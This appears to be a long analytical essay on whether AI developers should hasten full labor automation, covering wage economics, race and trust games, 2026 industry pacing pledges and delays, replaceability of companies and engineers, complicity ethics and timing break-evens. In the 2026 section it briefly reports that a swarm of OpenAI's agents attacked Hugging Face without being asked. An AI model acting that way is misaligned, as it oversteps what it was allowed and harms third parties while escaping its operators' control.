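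New kinds of work have replaced lost jobs before. David Autor and colleagues estimated that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had jobs with titles that didn't exist in 1940. Barnett responded to this argument in the article on falling wages that Drago quotes against him. He wrote that earlier machines automated particular tasks, so people could move to others, but an AI that can do any labor could do the new tasks too. He is right if such an AI exists and is cheap. Anyone who disagrees has to argue that AI won't become that capable or that cheap, or identify work that loses its value when a machine does it.

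Drago doesn't claim that assistance will win on every task forever. He warns that people are valuable customers only while they have wages to spend. If automation puts enough of them out of work, their demand will shrink, and AI that assists workers may become too expensive to compete, as he thinks nuclear power has. He concludes that developers have to start building it now. The founders' claim about the long run may therefore depend on the short run, because a company that hastens AI that replaces workers could shrink the market for AI that assists them.

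### Work that people want a human to do

Chess programs didn't put chess professionals out of work. A phone could beat grandmasters, but millions of people still follow their games because they want to see people play.

Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) calls goods "human-intrinsic" if people value them partly because humans provide them. A robot might reproduce a concert perfectly, mistakes included, but the audience pays partly to see people perform. If some goods are like this, machines can't do every job. The founders allow for this when they write of "virtually all" jobs.

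Even a mild preference for human work could let workers keep a large share of the economy's income. Forethought illustrates this with a formula for a person's satisfaction, 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)), where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L is the amount of human work. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human work only 1. But the number of machines can grow while the number of people stays about the same, and each additional machine-made good adds less satisfaction than the one before.

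A good's price depends on the value of one more unit of it. If L stays at 1, people spend about 9 percent of their money on human work when K is 1, 52 percent when K is 5, and 99 percent when K is 10. By then machine-made goods are so plentiful that they cost almost nothing, and people spend almost all their money on each other's performances.

Forethought nevertheless expects labor's share of income to fall toward zero. One reason is that other things will stay scarce too, such as land, minerals and historical artifacts. Mining now makes up 1.2 percent of the American economy, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6 percent. People also never get enough of some things machines may provide, such as extra years of life. And in a contest such as a war, more is always useful if the rival has more, so a government would keep buying weapons even if it already had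 plenty.

People's limited time may restrict the demand for human work even more, because an hour spent at a concert can't be spent on anything else. If machine-made entertainment becomes twice as enjoyable as a human performance, many people won't go to a concert even if it is free. People already spend much more in total on films than on live theater. Forethought compares human drivers to horses, which few people would go back to riding even if the rides were free.

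A high labor share of income wouldn't necessarily help most workers, either. It could go almost entirely to a few famous entertainers, while everyone else's wages shrank as a share of the economy. Hotel guests who would pay extra for a human pianist in the bar may not care whether a person or a machine cleaned their room.

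## Whether competition rules out slowing down

A hotel that keeps its cleaners after robots become cheaper may lose guests to the hotel next door. Barnett and colleagues argue that countries that refuse AI may similarly lose out to rivals, and they expect companies that ignore the coming of full automation to struggle. Many people conclude more broadly that anyone who holds back alone loses ground and achieves nothing, because rivals build the technology anyway. Barnett and colleagues don't go quite that far, since they accept that governments can delay a technology.

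Their prediction is also about the use of AI, not the pace of its development. A country could let its businesses use every model on the market while its laboratories took longer to develop the next one. It would give up only the advantage of having more powerful models sooner. That advantage may be large, particularly if the newest models help to build their successors, but nobody can estimate it from what a country would lose by doing without AI altogether.

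### Two games

Suppose two developers each choose to go fast or to go slow, which leaves time for safety work. Neither knows what the other will do. The table gives one developer's payoff, in arbitrary units, for each combination.

| | The other goes slow | The other goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| This developer goes slow | 4 | 0 |
| This developer goes fast | 5 in one game, 3 in the other | 2 |

If going fast alone is worth 5, a developer should go fast whatever it expects its rival to do. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival goes slow, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival goes fast. Both developers therefore go fast and get 2 each, although each would have got 4 if both had gone slow. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI laboratories on July 30, reporting that none of them could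 risk slowing down alone.

If going fast alone is worth only 3, a developer's best choice depends on p, the probability it assigns to its rival going slow. Going slow is worth 4p on average, and going fast is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so going slow is better when p is above two thirds. If both developers put p at 0.5, going slow is worth 2 and going fast is worth 2.5, so they race because neither trusts the other enough, even though both would like to go slow. If both put p at 0.8, going slow is worth 3.2 and going fast is worth 2.8, so neither races.

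The risk of disaster can turn the prisoner's dilemma into this game of trust. If winning alone is worth 5 when all goes well and 0 when the AI causes a disaster, a 40 percent chance of disaster lowers its average value to 3. Any chance above 20 percent lowers it below 4, the value of going slow together. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman similarly argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that if superintelligence is powerful enough to be worth racing for, the race is extremely dangerous, and the United States and China have more reason to cooperate than a prisoner's dilemma suggests.

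The developers also have to agree about the danger. A developer who shares Barnett's low estimate of the risk would value going fast alone at close to 5 and would always go fast. A more worried rival who knows this does better by going fast too, so one confident developer is enough to start a race.

Promises don't solve the problem. A developer that secretly intends to go fast still gains if its rival goes slow, so it has reason to make the same promise as an honest developer. The economist Robert Aumann made this point in 1990 about games where trust is the obstacle. Inspection works better. Suppose each developer thinks its rival is equally likely to be slow or fast, and that inspectors clear every slow developer but mistakenly clear 40 percent of fast ones. Once the rival has passed, the probability that it is slow is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), or 71 percent, which is above the two-thirds needed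 to justify going slow. In this example, the inspectors only need to catch more than half of the fast developers.

In the prisoner's dilemma, inspection has to be combined with a penalty, because a developer does better by going fast even when its rival is certain to go slow. A fine of 2 for going fast alone would lower the payoff from 5 to 3, which is less than the 4 each developer gets when both go slow. Repeated play can also deter cheating. If each developer goes fast for good once the other has done so, a cheat gains 1 in the first round and loses 2 in every later round. But that threat doesn't work if a single round decides everything, as it might if the winner's AI is powerful enough to stop anyone else from catching up.

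### How a race affects safety

The two games take the harm from racing as given. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), one of the first formal models of an AI race, derives it from the developers' own choices. The journal *AI and Society* later published the paper.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so taking precautions slows it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity between the teams. If e is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and if e is 1, they consider a rival's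 success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster if it wins, which happens one time in n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, so se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is above 1, teams choose complete safety.

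With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. With two teams and half the enmity, it falls to zero.

Surprisingly, the teams are safer when they know less about their capabilities. For two teams with full enmity and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows either capability, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if both know both. When both capabilities are known, a leader with a rival close behind cuts its precautions until the rival can no longer gain by overtaking. With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.3, because the rival would then have to drop all precautions just to draw level.

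In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *People must remain in control of the future* that it would publish its progress in perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts the next piece of text, even though rivals could use the information. In the race model, this kind of openness makes a close race more dangerous. But the teams in that model can't make agreements, whereas real developers can, and those who agree to stop at a certain level need a way to measure it. The effect of openness also depends on what developers disclose, since learning how capable a rival is can speed up a race and learning how careful it is can ease one.

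In the model, somebody always builds the AI, so it can't show whether full automation is inevitable, but it does give a reason to doubt that racing towards it would turn out well. The model also treats safety purely as a drawback. A reader in an online discussion of the paper, *AI arms race*, objected that an AI needs some safety to be effective in the real world. Customers do avoid software that deletes their files, but they may not be as cautious about rare catastrophes that mostly harm other people.

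### Words, delays and restraint in 2026

On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies, including some chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for setting the pace of automated AI development. The signers reasoned that no company or country can slow down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the founders' interview with Patel, supported the request but noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signers wanted mechanisms for later use, not a slower pace now. The letter only requests these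 tools, which developers in the game of trust lack.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on September 12 with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he now believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

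Amodei proposed that each leading developer give outside evaluators the same access employees have, that developers in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else.

The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same, and that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, agreed that the pace should slow. Altman added that developers needn't wait for a law or for an exemption from antitrust rules, which can forbid competitors to coordinate. He stressed that pacing did not mean stopping, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*.

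These replies were also only statements, but outsiders can check whether a company keeps a promise to admit evaluators. By November, Anthropic had invited METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to review its internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

Governments were less willing to slow down. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. These too were only statements, but they matter because the later steps of Amodei's proposal depend on governments.

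Yet American officials delayed some of their country's best models that summer. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6 and restrict access to parts of it. So competition with China doesn't always stop a government from slowing its own companies down.

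The companies also delayed work voluntarily. OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks before its first limited release. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what OpenAI calls "a real competitive cost". It gives no figure, and says it paused without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards.

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) adds that he would extend the delay if safety work fell short. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.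 Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day. Investors evidently didn't panic, though one day's trading in a company that had gone public 11 days earlier is weak evidence.

Anthropic came closest to restraint, as opposed to delay, when it withheld some advanced models from general release because they had not met its standards. A hold like this has no fixed end and lasts until the models improve. But the company was still releasing other models. It had announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*.

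Google doesn't seem to have slowed at all. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a Freedom Bunker post hostile to Amodei's plan. So Anthropic's delay may have done little to slow the industry, but it gave the company time to repair its own systems. The attack on Hugging Face came from one company's agents, and a company that takes more care can prevent some of its own accidents even if its rivals take no care.

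None of this contradicts step 2 of the founders' argument, because nobody gave anything up permanently. Amodei still calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable". OpenAI now says it would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future, and it invites other laboratories to make the same commitment. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes a bill by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. A lasting ban that other countries matched would be a counterexample, but the bill is only a proposal so far.

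### Slowing down together

Several proposals try to spare developers from having to slow down first. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, suggests that when a developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer should pause some of its work and the others should then pause related work. Nobody would resume until adequate safeguards were in place. A developer that admitted finding a danger would not lose ground to the others, provided that they paused as agreed.

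OpenAI's proposal of November 30 is similar, but it uses capability levels instead of failed tests. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behavior. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published eight days earlier.

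Amodei wants Congress to require a 60- to 90-day wait before a new model may help develop its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. A fixed wait slows developers more the faster they work. If each model needs the help of the one before it and takes 120 days to build, a 60-day wait lengthens the cycle from 120 days to 180. If AI cuts the building time to ten days, the same wait lengthens the cycle from ten days to 70 and limits developers to about five models a year.

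An older idea was to reduce the number of developers racing to build general AI. OpenAI promised in its charter to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that came close to building it first. This would typically apply if the project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, merging teams usually lowers the risk, but a merger also concentrates power, which Altman now lists among the main dangers of AI.

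Critics of these plans mostly object to who would be in charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race is dangerous, and argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable because regulations shape what is profitable. But he doesn't think Amodei should set the pace, since Anthropic is winning and a general slowdown would help it stay ahead. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, whom Freedom Bunker quotes, fears that large companies would write the rules to keep smaller ones out, and that nobody would control the regulator.

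Anthropic says it stays at the front partly so that others will copy its safety practices, which Amodei calls a race to the top. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that others then copy the racing as well, and that a company in second place could also set an example.

### How long a leader could wait

Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay because leads in AI are short. He estimated, according to ABC News, that leading American developers are seldom more than a few months apart and that Chinese models seldom trail American ones by more than six to 12 months. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead, a quarter of a six-month lead and an eighth of a 12-month lead.

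A leader gains the same amount of extra time by the point a rival catches up, whether it stops completely or just slows down. Suppose a rival would need nine months to reach the leader's present level. If the leader stops, it gains nine months for safety work. If it continues at half speed, the rival needs 18 months to catch up. In that time the leader makes the progress it would have made in nine months at full speed, so it has again gained nine months.

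By Amodei's figures, one American company acting alone could gain a few months, and all of them acting together could gain six to 12. He wants a year or two, so the rest would have to come from an agreement with China or from a longer lead. This helps explain why, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also supports tighter limits on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and better protection against the theft of models. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has other ways to slow China down and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. But such measures may also increase enmity, which leads every team to take fewer precautions in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

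Open models, which anyone can download and run, leave even less time. Epoch AI, the founders' former employer, estimated in October 2025 that open models trailed the best closed models by about three months on average.

All these figures are a rough guide at best. They measure how long followers take to match what the leader has already shown to be possible. Followers learn from the leader's publications and can train their models on its models' answers, so if the leader stopped, they would have less to copy and might slow down too. But a rival whose own AI doubled its rate of progress would close a nine-month gap in four and a half months. A rival could also match the leader's test scores but lack the computing power to run its model as widely, and full automation would need an enormous number of copies. A leader whose rival catches up hasn't necessarily lost, because it can speed up again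 with better safeguards, unless the first to go further gains an advantage that nobody can reverse.

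## How much difference one company or one engineer makes

Mechanize sells to laboratories that are racing each other, and they could buy from someone else if it closed. Barnett and colleagues rely on this when they write that the only alternative to hastening full automation is "to wait for others to initiate it in our absence".

How much Mechanize hastens full automation therefore depends on how much of its work they would do, and how soon.

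### Counting the days

Nobody has measured how much Mechanize's existence changes the date of full automation, so these figures are only illustrative. Suppose full automation is ten years (3,650 days) away, Mechanize supplies 1 percent of all training environments, and environments account for 20 percent of the pace of AI progress. Suppose also that rivals would replace 80 percent of Mechanize's work if it closed.

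Without Mechanize, the laboratories would lose 1 percent of their environments, but rivals would replace four fifths of that, leaving a shortfall of 0.2 percent. Environments account for a fifth of progress, so progress would be 0.04 percent slower. Over ten years, the delay would be about 1.5 days (3,650 × 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.2).

The table keeps everything else the same and varies the replacement rate.

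| Share of the work that others would replace | What would have to be true | Days gained over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| −20% | The company attracts imitators who add to its work | 8.8 |
| 0% | Nobody else would do any of it | 7.3 |
| 50% | Rivals would do half | 3.7 |
| 80% | Rivals would do most of it | 1.5 |
| 95% | Rivals would do nearly all of it | 0.4 |
| 100% | Rivals would do all of it, just as soon | 0 |
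| 120% | The company hires people who would have sped AI up more elsewhere | −1.5 |

The other inputs are just as uncertain. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year, and say contracts are often worth seven figures a quarter. A supplier with two or three contracts worth $1 million a quarter could earn about $10 million a year, or 1% of $1 billion. But Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, puts Anthropic's yearly spending on coding and computer-use environments in the tens of millions of dollars. If that spending were $40 million, one such contract would be a tenth of it.

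The 20 percent is even harder to estimate. Environments cost little compared with computing, on which OpenAI was projected to spend about $19 billion for research and development in 2026. But Barber and Denain point out that much of that computing could be wasted without good tasks. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher whom Zvi quotes, expected autonomy to be the slowest part of general AI to arrive and thought Mechanize's plan would directly advance it. If he is right, the company could matter more than its market share suggests, though it matters less if chips are the main constraint.

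*A BOTEC estimating the effects of an AI capabilities project*, a forum post, estimates how much a typical small AI project affects the timing and risk of advanced AI ("BOTEC" is short for "back-of-the-envelope calculation"). One commenter objected that the reasoning was broad enough to apply to every improvement in computing. It is that broad, but that doesn't make it wrong, because most improvements in computing probably do bring advanced AI closer, though most by very little.

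### The same days count for harm and for good

Suppose someone believes that each day of hastening saves 1,000 lives through earlier cures and causes 1,500 deaths through poorer preparation. Work that brings automation forward by 1.5 days then saves 1,500 lives and causes 2,250 deaths. If the replacement rate is 95 percent instead of 80, both numbers fall to about a quarter, and the work still does more harm than good. Replaceability can make the total effect small, but it doesn't change whether that effect is good or bad.

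A company contradicts itself if it tells critics that it makes no difference because others would do the work anyway, but tells recruits that they will save lives.

The founders' best reply is to admit that their work brings automation sooner and to defend that effect. This is consistent with Barnett's view that the benefits of faster AI outweigh any harm he can foresee. On that view, even a speedup of a day and a half is worth having, because it would reach eight billion people. But the founders could then no longer defend their work by saying that others will do it anyway, and their case would depend on whether earlier automation is better.

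Critics also have to be consistent about how much one company matters. When Mechanize launched, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, pointed out that many of the world's biggest companies were already trying to automate labor. He also expected automation to be a huge loss for most people. Both claims can be true, but if the biggest companies would go ahead regardless, one more start-up can add only a little to that loss.

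The rule has an exception, because a supplier can affect more than when automation arrives. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* that Plato, a competitor of Mechanize, checks an AI agent's result, how the agent reached it, and whether it followed the rules. If such checks produced more honest models than a rival's tasks would have, Plato could do a great deal of good without changing the date, and a careless supplier could likewise do a great deal of harm. Mechanize's founders can't rely much on this exception, since they believe that much the same technology will arrive in roughly the same way whoever builds it.

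### Whether rivals would fill the gap

Distill Intelligence reports, without confirmation, that Mechanize raised $9.1 million in April 2026. Many of Mechanize's rivals have raised more. Plato raised $16 million in October. Deeptune, which builds simulated workplaces for accountants, customer support staff and engineers, raised $43 million (Lazarus, 2026, *Andreessen Horowitz backs Deeptune’s $43M Series A*). Bespoke Labs, whose backers include people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, raised $40 million (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Stanciuc reports that Patronus AI raised $50 million in June. Prime Intellect, which offers environments as part of a wider set of tools for training AI, raised $130 million in a round that included Intel Capital. These five rounds total $279 million, about 30 times the figure reported for Mechanize.

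Larger companies are also in the market. The data supplier Surge, which Dataconomy says had $1.2 billion in revenue in a year, has set up a unit for environments. In October 2026 the training company micro1 said it would spend $1 billion on company data for building them. The laboratories also make their own environments, and one founder told Barber and Denain that the laboratories had recently brought substantially more of this work in-house.

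Money doesn't guarantee that rivals could do the same work, though. The people Barber and Denain interviewed found it very hard to make more tasks without lowering quality, and one founder said that only this difficulty kept the company's revenue from growing. Experts were fairly easy to find, but managing them and checking their work was hard. Laboratories also pay roughly four to five times as much for an environment that the supplier won't sell to anyone else. They would have little reason to pay extra if their competitors could quickly get an equivalent from another supplier.

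Economists would estimate the replacement rate from how strongly buyers and sellers respond to price. A new supplier pushes the price down slightly, so laboratories buy more and other suppliers make less. If a 1 percent fall in price raises purchases by 1 percent and cuts other suppliers' output by 4 percent, the newcomer displaces 4/(4 + 1), or 80 percent, of what it adds. If their output falls by only 1 percent, the rate is 50 percent. Suppliers limited by quality control can't easily expand when the price rises, which suggests a rate below 80 percent, at least in the short run. The rate should rise over several years as suppliers train more managers and laboratories build their own teams.

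A newcomer might also add to the market by attracting investors and imitators. The Information reported that investors were hearing pitches from dozens of reinforcement learning start-ups a week and that existing companies were moving into the field. Sacra's *Fleet* estimates that Fleet's annualized revenue grew from $1 million in 2025 to $60 million in April 2026.

But Mechanize probably didn't cause much of this growth. Sacra attributes Fleet's rise to demand from the labs. Barber and Denain trace the current wave of reinforcement learning to o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, before Mechanize existed. Some of the capital may also have moved from one supplier to another. Distill Intelligence lists Marco Mascorro, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, among Mechanize's investors, and Andreessen Horowitz led Deeptune's round.

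One decision can draw far more capital into a field while it is small than after it has grown. Drago traces the AI investment boom to the release of ChatGPT, which most people at OpenAI didn't expect to succeed. With so much money already in AI, another start-up makes less difference. Zvi says he no longer worries about more money going into AI development and cares instead about which abilities developers are advancing.

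### How replaceable an engineer is

If Mechanize has 40 employees who contribute equally, each one's share of the 1.5 days is about 53 minutes. If an engineer there had turned the job down, Mechanize would have hired someone else. If that person would have done 90 percent as much, the engineer brings full automation forward by about five minutes in ten years.

Whether 90 percent is realistic depends on the engineer. Drago says AI is extraordinarily short of people who can really advance it. He reports that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars, was turned down, and reportedly had to add $500 million before the researcher accepted. But in February 2026 Mechanize advertised for junior engineers who could write Python, with two years' experience at most and no background in AI. Many people fit that description. The company may still find few of them good enough, which would help explain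 why it has offered engineers salaries of up to $500,000.

Economists have studied replaceability by looking at what happens when workers die unexpectedly. In *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, Simon Jäger and Jörg Heining examined about 34,000 such deaths in Germany. The remaining staff's wages rose on average, particularly among colleagues in the same occupation, which suggests that employers needed those colleagues more because outsiders weren't perfect replacements. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay and colleagues found that when eminent life scientists died early, their collaborators published less in the field. Outsiders then published more, often drawing on different ideas, so even when others fill an eminent scientist's place, they may not do the same work.

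80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization from the effective altruism movement, emphasized replaceability in its early advice. In a 2015 article, it argued that replaceability was less important than it had suggested. An extra applicant makes jobs easier to fill, so employers hire somewhat more people in total. The person who would otherwise have been hired may also take a similar job elsewhere. An engineer who joins Mechanize might therefore push someone else into a job at Deeptune, and the industry would gain nearly a whole engineer. In that case the figure would be much closer to 53 minutes than to five, and it could be higher if the environment industry as a whole is short of staff.

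### Whether a replaceable act can be wrong

An engineer who thinks full automation will be harmful but wants the salary needs the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway, whereas the founders don't, because they think their work is good.

The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gave a version of the excuse in which other people benefit in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014). He argued that someone can often do more good by taking a well-paid job, even a morally controversial one, and donating much of the pay. If that person refused the job, somebody else would do most of the same harm but probably wouldn't donate. By this reasoning, an engineer who earns $500,000 a year at Mechanize and gives $200,000 of it to AI safety research could easily make up for hastening full automation by five minutes.

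Bernard Williams had described a similar case in 1973. George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, has a family to support and can't find work. A laboratory that develops such weapons offers him a job, and if he refuses, it will hire someone who would pursue the research with more enthusiasm. If only consequences count, George should accept. Williams thought this reasoning missed something important, because it treated George's deepest convictions as just one more item in the calculation.

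In "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975), Jonathan Glover examined the excuse that gives the paper its title. In his best-known example, 100 armed bandits each steal the lunch of one of 100 villagers, a bowl of 100 beans. Later the bandits decide to do no noticeable harm, so each takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, but all of them still go hungry. Glover concluded that a harm too small to notice still counts as a fraction of the total harm.

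A day and a half in ten years is comparable to one of those beans. Glover's example is a good reply to the claim that the effect is too small to matter, but not to the claim that it is zero. A bandit who holds back saves 100 beans, but he would save none if another bandit fully replaced him.

Derek Parfit dealt with that case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed the victim. Neither shooter makes a difference, since the victim would have died anyway, but it would be absurd to say that neither does anything wrong. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference by itself.

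In the illustrative figures, 100 suppliers each provide 1 percent of environments, and each calculates its own effect as about 1.5 days. Those effects add up to about 146 days. But if all 100 suppliers stopped and nobody replaced them, ten years of work would bring 730 fewer days of progress, measured at the present pace. The suppliers' separate calculations leave out most of the acceleration because each supplier assumes that the others will continue.

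Yet Parfit also warned against giving everyone an equal share of the total. In another of his examples, you are one of four people standing on a platform to raise a lift and save 100 trapped miners. A fifth person is ready to take your place, and you could save ten other people elsewhere by yourself. If you credited yourself with a quarter of the miners, you would stay, because 25 is more than ten. But you should go, because then everyone survives. By the same reasoning, an engineer who could do something much more useful than build environments shouldn't take credit for a fortieth of Mechanize's achievements.

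A different view is that taking part in a wrong matters whether or not it makes a difference. Glover discusses Alexander Solzhenitsyn's remark that lies may come into the world, but not through him. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argues that people are accountable for harms they intentionally help to bring about as part of a group. One of his examples is the bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircrews took part that no single crew made much difference to the destruction.

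One objection to Kutz's view is that it makes nearly everyone guilty, including the companies that supply laboratories with electricity. Kutz can answer that participants are guilty only if they share in the group's purpose. A power company sells electricity to anyone, but Mechanize states its goal of full automation in the second sentence of its job advertisement, so an engineer who applies can hardly claim ignorance of what the work is for.

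The founders' better reply is that full automation isn't wrong. Kutz's theory can't settle whether they are right. If they are, the people who help bring about full automation aren't to blame for it, and they might even claim some credit if participation counts regardless of the difference it makes.

A consequentialist can also object that refusing a job only to avoid personal complicity does very little for the people who will be harmed. That may be true of a single engineer who is easily replaced, but it is much less true of a large group who refuse together, because nobody could replace them all quickly. The 1,134 employees who signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI had at least begun to act as a group, though they weren't refusing to work.

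## Whether sooner is better

Employees who act together may be able to hasten or delay full automation, but they still have to decide which to do. The founders want it sooner, mainly because people will die waiting for cures. Their opponents want more time because hurried automation could kill far more people, or leave the survivors poor and powerless.

### The break-even

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts the number of deaths worldwide at about 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. The United Nations put the world's population at about 8.2 billion in 2024. If full automation would end all these deaths at once and only people now alive count, hastening it by a year would break even if doing so added 0.76 percentage points to the risk of extinction (62 million out of 8.2 billion).

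The break-even falls if automation prevents fewer deaths, or if future people count.

| Assumption | Lives saved by a year's hastening | Added extinction risk that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Automation prevents all deaths | 62 million | 0.76 points |
| It prevents half of them | 31 million | 0.38 points |
| It prevents a tenth of them | 6 million | 0.08 points |
| It prevents all deaths, and 100 billion future people also count | 62 million | 0.06 points |
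| It prevents all deaths, and 8.2 trillion future people also count | 62 million | 0.0008 points |

Counting future people lowers the break-even extinction risk, above which getting cures sooner is not worth the danger. Extinction would prevent their lives, and most of them would be born after the cures arrived even if automation were not hastened.

Counting lives also gives an 85-year-old's death the same weight as a child's. That is reasonable if the cures reverse aging, but much less so if they add only ten years to each life. Hastening automation by a year would then give 62 million people ten more years each, or 620 million years in all. By Bostrom's rough figure, people alive today have 40 years left on average, so with the extra ten, extinction would take 50 years from each of 8.2 billion people. The break-even would fall to about 0.15 percentage points.

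Nobody has measured how much risk automating a year sooner would add. The amount depends on the total risk and on how much of it a year of preparation would remove. At a total risk of 10 percent, a year's delay is worthwhile if it removes about a thirteenth of the risk. At 2 percent, the delay has to remove more than a third.

### When the end moves too

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord identifies a problem with hastening progress that arises even if haste doesn't make catastrophe more likely. He imagines a burst of progress that puts science, the economy, institutions and morals permanently a year ahead of where they would otherwise have been.

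Suppose humanity has five years left, with a quality of life of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, for a total of 60. If an asteroid will strike after the fifth year whatever people do, advancing progress by a year changes the sequence to 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15, for a total of 65. People skip the worst year and gain a better one at the end. But if the last step of progress is a weapon that destroys everyone, the advance also brings the weapon forward by a year. People then get only 11, 12, 13 and 14, for a total of 50, because they skip the first year without gaining another.

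Ord doesn't say which kind of ending is more likely. Progress wouldn't change when the sun dies or a volcanic catastrophe strikes, but it could bring nuclear war or the exhaustion of resources sooner. He suggests that the case for progress could still hold if the final years would be much better than the present ones. If they would be ten times as good, an advance gains nine units of value if the end is fixed and loses one if the end comes sooner too, so it breaks even with a 10 percent chance that the end is fixed.

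Barnett cares mainly about people alive now, and an end centuries away wouldn't affect them if they had ordinary lifespans. But the founders also hope that medicine will reverse aging. If it does, more people alive now will still be alive when the end comes, so its date will matter more to them.

Mechanize's work also differs from Ord's example because it brings forward only one kind of progress. A start-up that sells better training environments doesn't also move laws and safety research ahead by a year. Ord suggests it might be better to speed up moral and institutional progress, and perhaps even to delay technology.

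Earlier automation could shorten the time during which natural disasters threaten humanity, but this gain is tiny. Ord cites fossil evidence that the natural risk of extinction is below 1 in 1,000 per century, so gaining protection a year earlier would remove at most 0.001 percentage points of risk. The gain could be larger if automation also protected humanity from dangerous technologies other than AI, and Bostrom expects the danger from those to grow.

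### Choosing a launch date

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If it succeeds, everyone's yearly risk of death stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent, and people live another 1,400 years on average. Launching it therefore raises life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent (1 − 40/1,400). If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent (1 − 40/60).

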